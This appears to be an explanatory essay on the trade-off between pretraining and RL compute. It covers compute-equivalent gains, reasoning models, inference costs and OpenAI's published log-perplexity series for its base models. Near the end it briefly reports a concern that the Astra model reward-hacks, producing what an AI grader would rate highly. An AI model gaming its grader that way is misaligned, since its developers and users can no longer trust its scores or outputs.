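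The boundary also reflects only what people have tried, so a new training method could raise it at the same compute, as happened in mathematics. Pretraining compute clearly helps to predict the boundary, but the sigmoid's forecast of the share of newer models below it was off by 2.2 percentage points, and a forecast that ignored compute was off by only 3.6. Much of the remaining variation comes from differences between base models that FLOP counts don't measure, such as their training text.

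### The same post-training on different bases

Tan and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 models of different sizes the same RL training. The learning efficiency *k*, which sets how fast errors fall in their power law, grew with the number of parameters *N* as

*k*(*N*) = *K*max / (1 + *N*₀/*N*),

where *N*₀ is the size at which a model reaches half the maximum efficiency. A model three times that size reaches 75% and one nine times that size reaches 90%, so the advantage of a larger base shrinks as models grow. The gains were already small beyond 32 billion parameters. At equal compute, the 32-billion-parameter model led the 72-billion one early in training, because each step cost less and it could take more of them.

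In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) got a different result for model size. They pretrained models with 1 and 4 billion parameters on the same 50 billion tokens, then ran RL on the checkpoints without fine-tuning first. On MATH problems, the larger model started and finished higher but gained no more from RL. They then trained another 1-billion-parameter model on the same text plus 10 billion tokens heavy in mathematics and reasoning. This model gained much more from RL than either of the others.

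The two studies conflict less than they seem to, partly because Tan and colleagues measured the proportion of errors that RL removed, while Bansal and colleagues measured the gain in percentage points. The chess results may also explain some of the difference. In chess, the number of pretraining tokens affected the speed of RL more than the number of parameters did, and the 4-billion-parameter model had four times the parameters but no extra text. The added text increased the token count by only 20 percent, which could hardly account for its large effect, so its content must have mattered most. The text came from Olmo 3's mid-training mix, which includes reasoning traces and worked answers, and some of the benefit may come from familiarity with that style of solution.

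RL can work early in pretraining if the problems are easy enough. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised the smaller model's score on school mathematics from about 2% to about 18%, though some runs at that stage did not improve at all. In general, the better a base model did when allowed several attempts at each problem, the better it did after RL. A developer can therefore sample several answers to each problem to get a rough idea of how well a base model will do after RL before paying for the full run.

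Differences in training text could also explain why some model families respond better to RL than others. Tan and colleagues found that, with the same RL settings, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model peaked at about 50% accuracy and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model at about 59%. Zhang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon cite a study in which mid-training on structured reasoning data made Llama models comparable to Qwen after RL, without changing the Llama models' size.

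Skills missing from the base model can take a lot of training to add later. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a series of experiments on how models acquire skills, reports that when models finished pretraining without basic retrieval and reasoning skills, fine-tuning all their parameters failed to add such a skill unless it lasted about as long as pretraining. Fine-tuning for that long is really continued pretraining. In pipelines that save most reasoning examples for the later stages, models only began to answer even questions that require linking two facts at 8 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens. The series recommends mixing such examples into pretraining from early on.

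Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 shows that RL can improve a model that has seen no reasoning traces. Microsoft AI also used no text from language models in pretraining. The model still improved steadily over thousands of RL steps, and the finished version scored 97.0% on AIME 2025. But the base model had about 35 billion active parameters (those it uses for each token) and had trained on 33.55 trillion tokens, so it probably already had most of the component skills, and RL could teach it to use them in long solutions.

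The best problems for RL also depend on the base model. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) finds that the return on RL depends on how the base model and the problem set interact, as well as on total compute. Problems that a weak base almost never solves may be ideal for a stronger one, which may find the weak base's best problems too easy to learn from. Using the same problems for every base can therefore make a good base look as if it gains little from RL.

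Whether the gains from the two routes add, multiply or shrink therefore depends largely on the starting score. In the chess table, where scores were low, a better base gained more points and the effects roughly multiplied. The gain has to shrink as scores approach the test's maximum. If RL halves the errors of a model that scores 40% and one that scores 80%, the weaker model gains 30 points and the stronger only 10. The larger chess models also quickly neared the maximum score on the easiest puzzles. A small gain on an easy benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a strong base has stopped benefiting from RL.

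### How much compute developers give to RL

Few companies publish how they divide compute between pretraining and post-training, but two open projects allow a comparison. According to Khatri and colleagues, R1-Zero's RL run used 3.75% as much compute as its base model's pretraining, which took about 2.7 million GPU-hours. For Olmo 3 Think, the figure was about 9% in GPU-hours and much lower in FLOP.

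Both shares are far below the 20 to 28% that worked best in chess. If the chess pattern holds even roughly for language models, these developers could have improved their models cheaply by doing more RL on their existing base models. OpenAI's tenfold increase in RL compute from o1 to o3 would make sense for the same reason.

That opportunity is limited, because scaling up RL adds little to total compute only while RL's share is small. If a developer starts at R1-Zero's ratio, with 100 units of compute for pretraining and 3.75 for RL, ten times as much RL takes 37.5 units and raises the total by a third. Another tenfold increase takes 375 units and multiplies the total by almost three and a half. The early reasoning models were trained while RL's share was still small, so their rate of improvement is a poor guide to how much compute the next tenfold increase will take.

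Mid-training also takes a growing amount of compute in some projects. MAI-Thinking-1's mid-training on 3.55 trillion tokens took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, or 70% of the compute used to pretrain the larger Olmo 3 model. Comparisons of RL with pretraining can therefore change noticeably depending on whether pretraining includes mid-training.

### When to do more RL and when to train a new base

A developer starting from nothing can use a simple rule. Suppose that near the planned budget, ten times as much pretraining is worth *a* points on the tests that matter, and ten times as much RL is worth *b* points. One more unit of compute then adds an amount proportional to *a*/*C*pre if it goes to pretraining, where *C*pre is the compute already planned for it, and to *b*/*C*RL if it goes to RL. At the best split the two are equal, so RL's share of the total is

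*b* / (*a* + *b*).

If *a* is 15 and *b* is 5, RL should get 25%. The 20% share in the chess study would follow if a tenfold increase in pretraining helped four times as much as a tenfold increase in RL, and the 28% share would follow if it helped 2.6 times as much.

Most developers already have a base model. If they continue RL from their current model, all the extra compute goes toward improving it from the start. A new base model has to repeat all the pretraining the old one had before it can do better.

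The following example uses made-up numbers to illustrate this. A company has spent 100 units on its base and 4 on RL. Tenfold increases are again worth 15 and 5 points. The company can put its whole new budget into RL on the old base, or train a new base with 75% of the budget and use the rest for RL on that. The table gives the change in score from the current model:

| New budget | More RL on the old base | New base with its own RL |
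|---|---|---|
| 30 | +4.6 | −8.4 |
| 100 | +7.1 | +2.1 |
| 200 | +8.5 | +8.1 |
| 300 | +9.4 | +11.6 |
| 1,000 | +12.0 | +22.1 |

More RL on the old base adds more capability than training a new base until the budget is a little over twice what it took to train the old one. The first extra unit of RL adds almost half a point, but once RL has used 100 units, another unit adds only 0.02 points. With a budget of 1,000 units, training a new base adds nearly twice as much as more RL.

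The break-even point depends on the assumptions. If RL on the old base can add at most 6 more points, because it hits a ceiling or the company runs out of suitable problems, the new base is the better choice from about 157 units. If there is no such limit, but the company has learned to get twice as much from each unit of pretraining since it built the old base, the new base gains another 4.5 points and is the better choice from about 107 units. The table may also understate the value of the new base, because it uses the same return on RL for both bases, while in the chess study bases with more pretraining tokens improved faster.

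The values of *a* and *b* depend on what the company wants to improve. Judging by MMLU-Pro, *b* is close to zero for broad knowledge, so more RL on the old base would be mostly wasted. For math problems that the model sometimes solves, *b* can be large, and more RL is the obvious choice until the gains level off.

If the model lacks one particular skill, some mid-training on the existing base may be better than either option in the table. It can supply the skill at a small fraction of the cost of a new base.

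## Putting both routes on one scale

Researchers compare the two routes by expressing each gain as the amount of extra pretraining that would have produced it. They do this because the routes usually raise scores on different tests, and the compute used usually isn't known for both. A point on one test isn't worth the same as a point on another, and some improvements need almost no training compute.

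### Compute-equivalent gain

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) calls this unit the compute-equivalent gain. A model is pretrained with compute *C*, then improved without a new pretraining run. If an unimproved model would need compute *C*′ to match its score, the gain is *C*′/*C*. The compute for both models should be split well between parameters and tokens, since a badly planned large run would overstate the gain.

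If each tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds *s* points to a score, and the improvement adds *g* points, then

compute-equivalent gain = 10^(*g*/*s*).

Suppose using ten times the pretraining compute adds 5 points to a test score, and a fine-tuning method adds 4. The method's gain is 10^(4/5), or about 6.3, which means it raises the score as much as using 6.3 times the pretraining compute would. A method that added 5 points would have a gain of 10, and one that added 10 points would have a gain of 100.

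The same formula can convert RL compute into equivalent pretraining compute. In the earlier example of a company choosing between more RL and a new base model, a tenfold increase in RL compute added 5 points, and a tenfold increase in pretraining compute added 15. Each tenfold increase in RL compute therefore gave the same gain as multiplying pretraining compute by 10^(5/15), or about 2.2.

### A survey of cheap improvements

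Davidson and colleagues applied the measure to published results for what they call post-training enhancements. Their term is broader than post-training in the usual sense, because it covers anything that improves a finished model, including prompts and software that involve no training. They sorted the methods into tools, prompting, scaffolding (programs that organise a model's work into steps), ways of choosing among several answers, and better fine-tuning data. These are some of their estimates:

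| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer: fine-tuning to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts and mathematics, none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Chain-of-thought prompting: worked examples that show the reasoning | About 9 on several tests | None | Up to 10 times |
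| Verification: a trained checker picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on school mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |
| LATS: an agent that tries actions and learns from failures | Over 10 on programming | None | About 80 times |
| Orca: a small model fine-tuned on a larger one's explanations | About 10 | 2.5% | Unchanged |
| InstructGPT: fine-tuning and RL on human judgments | Over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many language tests | 0.3% | Unchanged |

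On the narrow tests they suited, most of the methods improved performance more than a fivefold increase in pretraining compute would have, and some improved it more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning a model to use them typically took less than 1% of the compute used in the original training.

The individual figures are rough, because the team ran no experiments of its own. Where possible, it looked for cases where a small model with the enhancement beat a larger one without it. For example, a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model with verification did better on school mathematics than the 175-billion-parameter version with ordinary fine-tuning. The larger model had used about 26 times the compute, so the gain from verification was at least 26-fold.

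Where the published results contained no such pair, the team sometimes assumed a straight line between score and the logarithm of compute. On a test that requires combining facts from several articles, GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 15 points with an estimated ten times the compute. LATS beat an earlier agent by 39 points, which on that line is equivalent to increasing compute by a factor of 10^(39/15), or about 400. But the line was drawn from only two models' scores, and if their true difference were 20 points instead of 15, the estimate would fall to about 90.

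A poorly scaled comparison model can inflate the result, as happened with chain-of-thought prompting. The estimate of 9 comes from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had 540 billion parameters but only 780 billion training tokens, or 1.4 per parameter. More pretraining compute therefore improved these models less than it should have, which made prompting look more valuable. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with newer models, they got smaller gains.

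Researchers also tend to publish the tests on which their method does best, which pushes the estimates up. Many of the estimates are lower bounds, which pushes them down, and nobody knows which effect is larger. The survey is better evidence that cheap methods can be worth a factor of ten on some tests than it is for any particular number.

A survey at one date also can't show how quickly such gains accumulate. That matters for the risks of a model whose parameters are public or stolen, because other people can keep improving it. Lifland, Becker and Campos extended the survey's estimates into a trend over time in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* (2024), written for SaferAI. Their rates of improvement were very rough, and they warned that the work contained a lot of guesswork. They concluded that forecasting needed new experiments, and one of their priorities was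 to find out how well different enhancements combine.

### What reasoning training is worth

The first reasoning models, released after the survey, cost little more to train than the models they were probably based on, but did much better at mathematics and science. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg expressed that improvement as an equivalent increase in pretraining compute.

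Ho and Berg fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models as pretraining compute increased. They found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score and divided it by the compute of GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor. On GPQA Diamond, this ratio was about 9 for o1 at its high setting. Across OpenAI and Anthropic models and two mathematics tests, the estimates mostly fell between 1 and 100, with a central value of around 10. They thought the reasoning models had probably used less than 20% more training compute than their predecessors.

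Ho and Berg also used Anthropic's models to split the gain between training and longer answers. They assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. Users can run Claude 3.7 Sonnet with or without extended thinking, in which it reasons at length before answering. Ho and Berg credited the improvement without extended thinking to training, and any further improvement with it to longer answers. The two contributions were roughly equal factors, so a tenfold total gain would be about 3.2 from training times 3.2 from longer answers.

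Ho and Berg call their estimates highly uncertain. Several of the model pairings are guesses, and few models have both a known compute figure and the right test scores. The curve may also overstate the effect of compute, because OpenAI's later GPT models had better pretraining recipes as well as more compute. Matching o1 with compute alone might therefore take more compute than the curve implies, in which case the estimated gain from reasoning training would be too low.

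Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, used the same data in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025) and got a very different split. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even without extended thinking, so some of the gain that Ho and Berg had attributed to training came from longer answers.

Ord plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the number of tokens it wrote, on a logarithmic scale, and they fell close to a straight line. He extended the line back to the number of tokens that Claude 3.5 Sonnet used. The gap between the line and the older model's score at that point is what training added at equal length. The rest of the improvement comes from moving along the line to longer answers. In percentage points, the results were:

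| Test | Training, at equal length | Longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The difference in answer length explains much of the disagreement. On MATH, answers up to 30 times as long added 28 points, or about 19 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, writing two to three times as many tokens adds 6 to 9 points. Together with the 6 points from training, that makes 12 to 15 of the 34 points, or 34 to 44%, which is not far from Ho and Berg's figure of half.

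Ord's correction is sound, but it uses a straight line, which can't continue all the way to 0% or 100%. When he used an S-shaped curve for the practice AIME, the share from training rose but stayed well below half. The analysis also covers only one pair of models and depends on the guess that one was built on the other.

Ord's 82% is the share of the gain that a user has to pay for in tokens, but it doesn't show how much the older model would have gained from longer answers alone. The 28-point gain on MATH required both the extra tokens and a model that could use them, and Ord says that RL taught the model to use them. Without that training, the older model might have filled much of the extra text with repetition or detours.

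### RL compute and inference compute

The first reasoning models had received so little RL that their scores don't show how much more it could add. Ord estimated the return on additional RL in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), mainly from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. One shows o1's AIME score rising as RL compute increases about a hundredfold, and the other shows it rising over a similar increase in inference compute.

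A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points per tenfold increase. The same increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, or 16 to 17 points per tenfold increase. RL therefore needed about twice as many tenfold increases to produce the same improvement, so multiplying RL compute by *r* raised the score about as much as multiplying inference compute by √*r*. For example, 10 times the RL compute was equivalent to about 3 times the inference compute, and 10,000 times the RL compute to about 100 times the inference compute.

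OpenAI's chart for o3 is roughly consistent with this. Across o1 and o3, the score rises from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute, or 15.5 points per tenfold. In a separate comparison, o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 to get the same scores, which fits the rule for a tenfold difference in RL compute. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3, but this is weaker evidence because Ord inferred GPT-5's RL compute from the rule itself.

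Ord then converted RL compute into pretraining compute. Earlier studies suggested that a hundredfold increase in training compute, the usual step between early GPT generations, improves a model about as much as a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute. Getting the same improvement from RL takes 1,000 squared, or a million, times as much RL compute. Multiplying pretraining compute by *p* therefore has the same effect as multiplying RL compute by *p*³, so the compute-equivalent gain from ten times the RL compute is the cube root of 10, or about 2.2. The made-up example above happens to use the same rate.

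A gain of 2.2 takes little extra compute while RL is a small part of training, but once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, a further tenfold increase in RL multiplies total training compute by 5.5. Ord argued that xAI had reached this point with Grok 4 and that the other leading companies were close to it. After GPT-5, he expected only one or two more increases that would add little to the total.

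The millionfold figure is much less reliable than the comparison between the o1 charts, because it multiplies one uncertain conversion by another and then extends the result far beyond the data. Ord attributed RL's poor return to the small amount of information in each RL score. A reader called Jacob challenged that explanation in the comments on *How well does RL scale*, the forum version of the essay. If RL were 10,000 times less efficient than pretraining throughout, every point on its curve would need 10,000 times the compute, but the score would still rise by the same amount for each tenfold increase in compute. The curve would be flatter only if RL became less efficient as it went on.

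Ord accepted this and suggested that growing answer length might be part of the cause. In DeepSeek's R1-Zero run, the average answer grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. Each step used more compute than the last, so total compute grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A hundred times the compute then allows only ten times the steps, which halves the slope. A developer could limit this effect by controlling answer length. Jacob guessed that the true exponent is between 1.5 and 2, not 3, which would make ten times the RL compute equivalent to 3.2 to 4.6 times the pretraining compute.

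Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also warns against relying on slopes read from a few points on charts whose axes mostly lack numbers. The slope also depends on the training method. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, one RL recipe had more than twice the slope of another on comparable tests, though with far less compute than o1 or o3 used. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was such a small part of the cost. The o1 charts are therefore good evidence about the return on RL in 2024, but later methods may well do better.

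Another objection is that matching scores on AIME overlooks the purpose of RL. A commenter on Ord's essay argued that extra inference eventually stops helping any given model, and that RL raises the level at which this happens. Epoch AI agrees that RL can make some tasks possible that the earlier model couldn't have done with any amount of inference. RL's benefit on those tasks can't be expressed as an equivalent amount of inference.

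### Paying once or paying at every use

A developer pays for training once, however many people use the model. Longer answers cost more each time someone uses it, so the cheaper way to get a given improvement depends on how much people use the model.

If ten times the pretraining compute improved the larger Olmo 3's answers as much as lengthening them from 500 tokens to 10,000, the better choice would depend on how many answers were needed. The extra pretraining would take about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If parameters and tokens grow by the same factor, the new model has about 3.2 times as many parameters, so a 500-token answer takes 1.0 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. A 10,000-token answer from the old model takes 6.4 × 10¹⁴. The larger model therefore saves 5.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per answer, which offsets its extra training after about 18 billion answers. A service that gave a billion answers a day would reach that number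 in less than three weeks. A laboratory that needed only a few thousand difficult proofs would use far less compute by generating long answers with the old model.

Ord expects this cost to slow progress. Companies used to be able to recover the cost of a larger training run by adding users, but more users don't help with a cost that every answer incurs. Many people pay about $1 a day for a chatbot, and Ord doubts that most would pay more than about $10 a day in the near future. If he is right, companies could offer consumers about ten times as much inference, and more than that would require cheaper computing. The commenter replied that customers will pay more for models that can do longer and more valuable tasks. That seems more likely for businesses than for consumers.

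Epoch AI's main reply is that the cost of a given level of ability falls quickly. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, or roughly fivefold per year. Epoch AI puts the overall trend at very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. Distillation, shorter reasoning and better chips contribute. Some of the fall may reflect small models that do better on benchmarks than in practice. The trend also doesn't make new abilities cheap when they first appear.

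Inference spending can also rise because models are doing larger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes comparing a model's cost with what a person would charge for the same task. A model that does a task ten times as large for ten times the money is as good value as before. By this standard, only a rise relative to human cost counts as buying performance with inference.

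Redwood Research used data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete. It found that, on tasks each leading model completes half the time, cost relative to a human's had not risen from one model to the next. The trend towards longer tasks barely slowed even with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost. Ord had found moderate evidence in METR's data that hourly costs were rising, so the two disagree about whether recent progress on long tasks depends on spending more per hour of human work. But a stable ratio to human cost doesn't conflict with Ord's split for Claude on mathematics, where the problems stayed the same and the answers got longer.

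### Where the common scale fails

A compute-equivalent gain is specific to the test used to measure it. Ho and Berg found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain with its longest thinking was four times as large on the practice AIME as on GPQA Diamond. About 10% of the benchmarks they checked showed essentially no improvement from reasoning, and reasoning barely improved models' creative writing or their ability to work out where a photograph was taken. Pretraining, by contrast, tends to improve many skills at once. A method with a gain of 10 on mathematics is therefore much less useful than ten times the pretraining compute, unless the user only wants mathematics.

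A gain can also be large because extra pretraining barely raises the test score. In the first example, 4 extra points gave a gain of 6.3 because ten times as much pretraining added 5 points. If it added only 1 point, the same 4 points would give a gain of 10,000, though users would see the same improvement. Davidson and colleagues calculated a gain of 1.2 million for one combination of fine-tuning and voting among answers on MATH problems, and they considered some of their figures of this kind implausibly high.

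Gains from separate methods don't simply multiply either. If two methods each add 4 points where ten times the pretraining compute adds 5, each is worth about 6.3 times the compute. Multiplying those gains gives about 40, which assumes the methods add 8 points together. If they mostly correct the same mistakes and add only 5 points together, the combined gain is 10. Davidson and colleagues suspected that such overlap is common but had too few studies of combined methods to measure it. Two methods can also add more together than the sum of their separate gains, as RL and long answers probably do.

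The result also depends on the size of the model. Suppose a prompting method adds 5 points to a large model and nothing to a model trained with a tenth of the compute, and that its benefit grows steadily in between. Suppose also that ten times the pretraining compute adds 5 points. Without the method, the large model would need ten times the compute to score as well. But a developer who used the method to save compute could cut compute only to about a third before the score fell below the original. The gain is therefore 10 or about 3, depending on the definition, and both definitions are reasonable.

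Sometimes no amount of pretraining would match the improvement. A language model without tools can't run a program or look up this morning's news, however much text it has read, so the gain from giving it those tools has no finite value. Even when the gain is finite, the equivalent training run may be impossible because there isn't enough text for it. For agents, Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing one agent design with another instead of with a bare model, but they found little published data that would allow this.

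## What the release histories of frontier models show

Frontier companies rarely publish controlled scaling experiments, but their past releases provide some evidence about post-training and new large training runs. In some periods, one advanced while the other barely did. Developers seldom say which base model a new release uses, so it is hard to tell what changed in each model. OpenAI made this a little easier on 22 November 2026, when it published the log-perplexity of its base models since GPT-3.5.

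### OpenAI's log-perplexity series

In the post, Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor. A model that predicts text well can be used to compress it, because a token to which the model assigns probability *p* can be stored in about −log₂ *p* bits. Lowering log-perplexity from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 reduces the average from 1.31 bits per token to 1.10, which makes the compressed text 16% smaller.

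The figures describe base models, before post-training, and the test text is the fixed snapshot of company code mentioned earlier. Pachocki chose it because OpenAI relies on those numbers most, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. He concedes that code is a poor guide to the general ability of older models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3. The table adds the probability that each model gives the correct next token, as a geometric average:

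| Log-perplexity | Model | Average probability | What Pachocki associates with this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | 40% | Productive use of a chain of thought |
| Below 0.80 | Recent models | Over 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | The model behind OpenAI's mathematics results | 47% | Solutions to open mathematics problems |
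| 0.68 to 0.70 | Future models | 50 to 51% | Further abilities, not yet known |

The increase from 40% to 47% applies to every token, so it compounds over a passage. The model at 0.76 assigns a 100-token passage about 3 million times as much probability as GPT-4 does.

Pachocki infers that progress in pretraining is the main source of surprising new abilities. He says in OpenAI's post that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which level. (He also proposes that developers agree on limits based partly on this number.)

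Pachocki's best example is mathematics. OpenAI gave its models open problems for more than a year, and groundbreaking results came one after another once it switched to a model at about 0.76. A sudden change on the same task fits the idea that some abilities need the loss to fall below a threshold, as Du and colleagues found for school mathematics. But they compared many models trained on the same text, while Pachocki describes one switch between two models, and the newer model probably had better post-training as well. thezvi believes Pachocki's account but asks how much of the correlation is due to everything about the models improving over time.

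### A flat stretch, then a steep one

thezvi reads the chart as showing that OpenAI's base models hardly improved between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

The finished models improved a great deal over much of that period. According to Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, GPT-4 scored 25 out of 100 on a composite of leading benchmarks, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 69. That is a gain of about 18 points a year from models whose bases had nearly the same loss. Many commentators still called GPT-5 a disappointment. Obsolete attributes this to commentators comparing GPT-5 with rivals a few months old, but GPT-4 with much older technology.

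Pretraining research may have continued even though the loss curve was flat. Obsolete puts the price of processing a million tokens at $37.50 for GPT-4 and $3.44 for GPT-5, an elevenfold drop. Prices also depend on chips and profit margins, but some of the drop probably came from smaller base models that predicted text as well as GPT-4. By mid-2024, other developers' models matched GPT-4 at a fraction of its size. A cheaper base model also lowers the cost of RL and long answers, so some of the progress that thezvi credits to post-training depended on better pretraining.

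The flat years also fit Pachocki's view that post-training draws out abilities that pretraining created. He says GPT-4 could already use a chain of thought productively, and that this motivated the work that led to reasoning models. If he is right, OpenAI spent almost three years drawing out abilities that a base model of GPT-4's quality already had. But the history would look much the same if RL had added new abilities.

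OpenAI's base models improved again from GPT-5.3 onwards. thezvi sees a huge leap from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap to OpenAI's next internal model. If GPT-5.2's base was still near 0.91, OpenAI reached 0.76 less than a year later, nearly twice the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI attributes the change mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automated research. Post-training also continued in 2026, so the year's new abilities can't all be credited to better base models.

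The reception of GPT-6.2 shows that a better base may not make users like a model more. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi describes the Astra version as very intelligent but bad at working out what the user wants, and says that most of the feedback was negative. On testing firm Artificial Analysis's composite index, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 led at its highest setting, and one setting lower it tied with its rivals at 62. That index uses different tests from Obsolete's composite, so the 62 can't be compared with GPT-5's 69. thezvi also warns of reward hacking, because Astra seems good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. That looks more like a fault in post-training than in the base.

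### How far to trust the curve

A new tokenizer may partly explain the flat stretch. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, while GPT-4o and o4-mini use the newer o200k, according to OpenAI's *gpt oss*. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it usually cuts the same text into fewer tokens, which raises the log-perplexity. thezvi mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this.

Suppose o200k cuts OpenAI's code into 5% fewer tokens. GPT-4's score of 0.91 would then equal 0.91/0.95, or about 0.96, on the new scale. A later model that also scored 0.91 would look no better than GPT-4, although it had improved by 0.05, more than half the gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. This would not affect the steep fall in 2026 if OpenAI kept the same tokenizer.

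Ord also worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. thezvi doubts this but thinks it is possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it has only a little held-out data. With so little data, a few unusual files can shift the average. If the losses on single tokens have a standard deviation of 2, for example, a test of 10,000 independent tokens has a standard error of 0.02. Tokens from the same file aren't independent, which makes the error larger. But every model predicts the same text, so much of the error cancels in a comparison of two models. Chance could easily obscure small differences between neighbouring models, but it is unlikely to explain a fall of 0.15.

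The choice of text may matter more than the amount. A base model trained on more code, or on code styled like OpenAI's, would score better on this test without being better at other things. Lourie and colleagues found that which of two training corpora did better depended on whether they measured loss on web text or on code. A second test set of ordinary prose would show whether the flat and steep stretches appear there too.

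Even a perfect measure of prediction would leave out part of a model's quality. Google DeepMind researchers object that a low score doesn't prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS. The metric also misses the gains from chain-of-thought reasoning, as Pachocki acknowledges. A flat curve is therefore evidence that the base model didn't improve, but other tests are needed to measure how much post-training added.

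The unknown floor makes it hard to say how much progress a given fall represents. Pachocki expects the curve to flatten as it nears the floor, while smaller falls bring larger leaps in intelligence, according to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*. The scaling law shows how this could happen. In the 2024 re-fit, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 34% of the loss above the floor. If the same rate held for OpenAI's code, the falls in its series would correspond to these increases in effective compute, which counts both extra compute and better recipes:

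| Assumed floor | From 0.91 to 0.76 | From 0.76 to 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 5 times | 2.5 times |
| 0.50 | 13 times | 6 times |
| 0.65 | 120 times | 280 times |

The next fall would need less effective compute than the last one if the floor is low, but more than twice as much if the floor is 0.65, even though the fall is only half as large. These numbers are illustrative because the rate comes from DeepMind's models and text, but the difference between them is why nobody can infer the pace of progress directly from the slope of the curve.

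### Microsoft's base model

Microsoft has since published a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its own MAI-2 Base, which it tested on OpenAI's evaluation set with OpenAI's permission. The model uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI's, so the numbers are directly comparable. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, puts it in roughly the same range as the base of GPT-5.6 Sol.

He had made a stronger claim to employees on 15 October, according to Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute*. He told them that Microsoft's base model was better than the one behind GPT-5.6 Sol, nicknamed Spud, and had taken a quarter of the compute. IT之家's *在 OpenAI 擅长的领域打败 OpenAI* names the model as MAI-Base-2 and says Microsoft released it the same day.

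If the two base models are about equal and the compute figure is right, Microsoft's recipe was four times as efficient. tmychow assumes that efficiency improves that much in a single year, so Microsoft may simply have trained its model later, with newer methods. Suleyman based the comparison on Microsoft's technical information about OpenAI's models, which outsiders can't check.

A test made of code may also favour Microsoft's model. Code made up about 55% of the mid-training text for its earlier MAI-Thinking-1. If the new base model used a similar mix, its score could overstate how well it predicts other text. Suleyman expects companies will need other test sets, and bits per byte instead of log-perplexity, to compare models with different tokenizers.

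No comparable public series exists for Anthropic or Google. At the end of November 2026, thezvi was still urging both companies to publish theirs, and he limits his conclusion about the flat years to OpenAI.

### GPT-4.5 against the reasoning models

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, had a much larger base model than GPT-4o. Its developers judged it mainly by loss and perplexity, not by benchmarks. They also saw pretraining as compression, according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, and expected even small improvements in loss to have disproportionately large effects on a model's behaviour.

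GPT-4.5 disappointed many people, even though tmychow found that its scores were about what you would expect from its extra compute. Josh You told Transformer he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. By then OpenAI also had o1, which had made large gains over GPT-4o. Ho and Berg estimate that those gains took little extra training compute.

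That made reasoning training look like a far better investment than a larger base. But o1 and GPT-4.5 differ in two ways, because o1 had a smaller base and was trained to reason at length, while GPT-4.5 had a larger base without that training. Separating the two effects takes four models:

| Base | Without reasoning training | With reasoning training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's, or similar | GPT-4o | o1, o3 and probably GPT-5 |
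| GPT-4.5's, or similar in log-perplexity | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5.5 |

GPT-5.5 belongs in the last cell because thezvi notes that it and GPT-4.5 have similar scores on OpenAI's chart. The two models may have different bases, and may differ in size and training text, but the similar scores suggest that OpenAI already had a base of about GPT-5.5's quality in early 2025. If so, GPT-4.5's poor reception is better evidence that a strong base needs reasoning training than that larger bases had stopped being useful. OpenAI may have delayed that training because RL costs more with a larger model.

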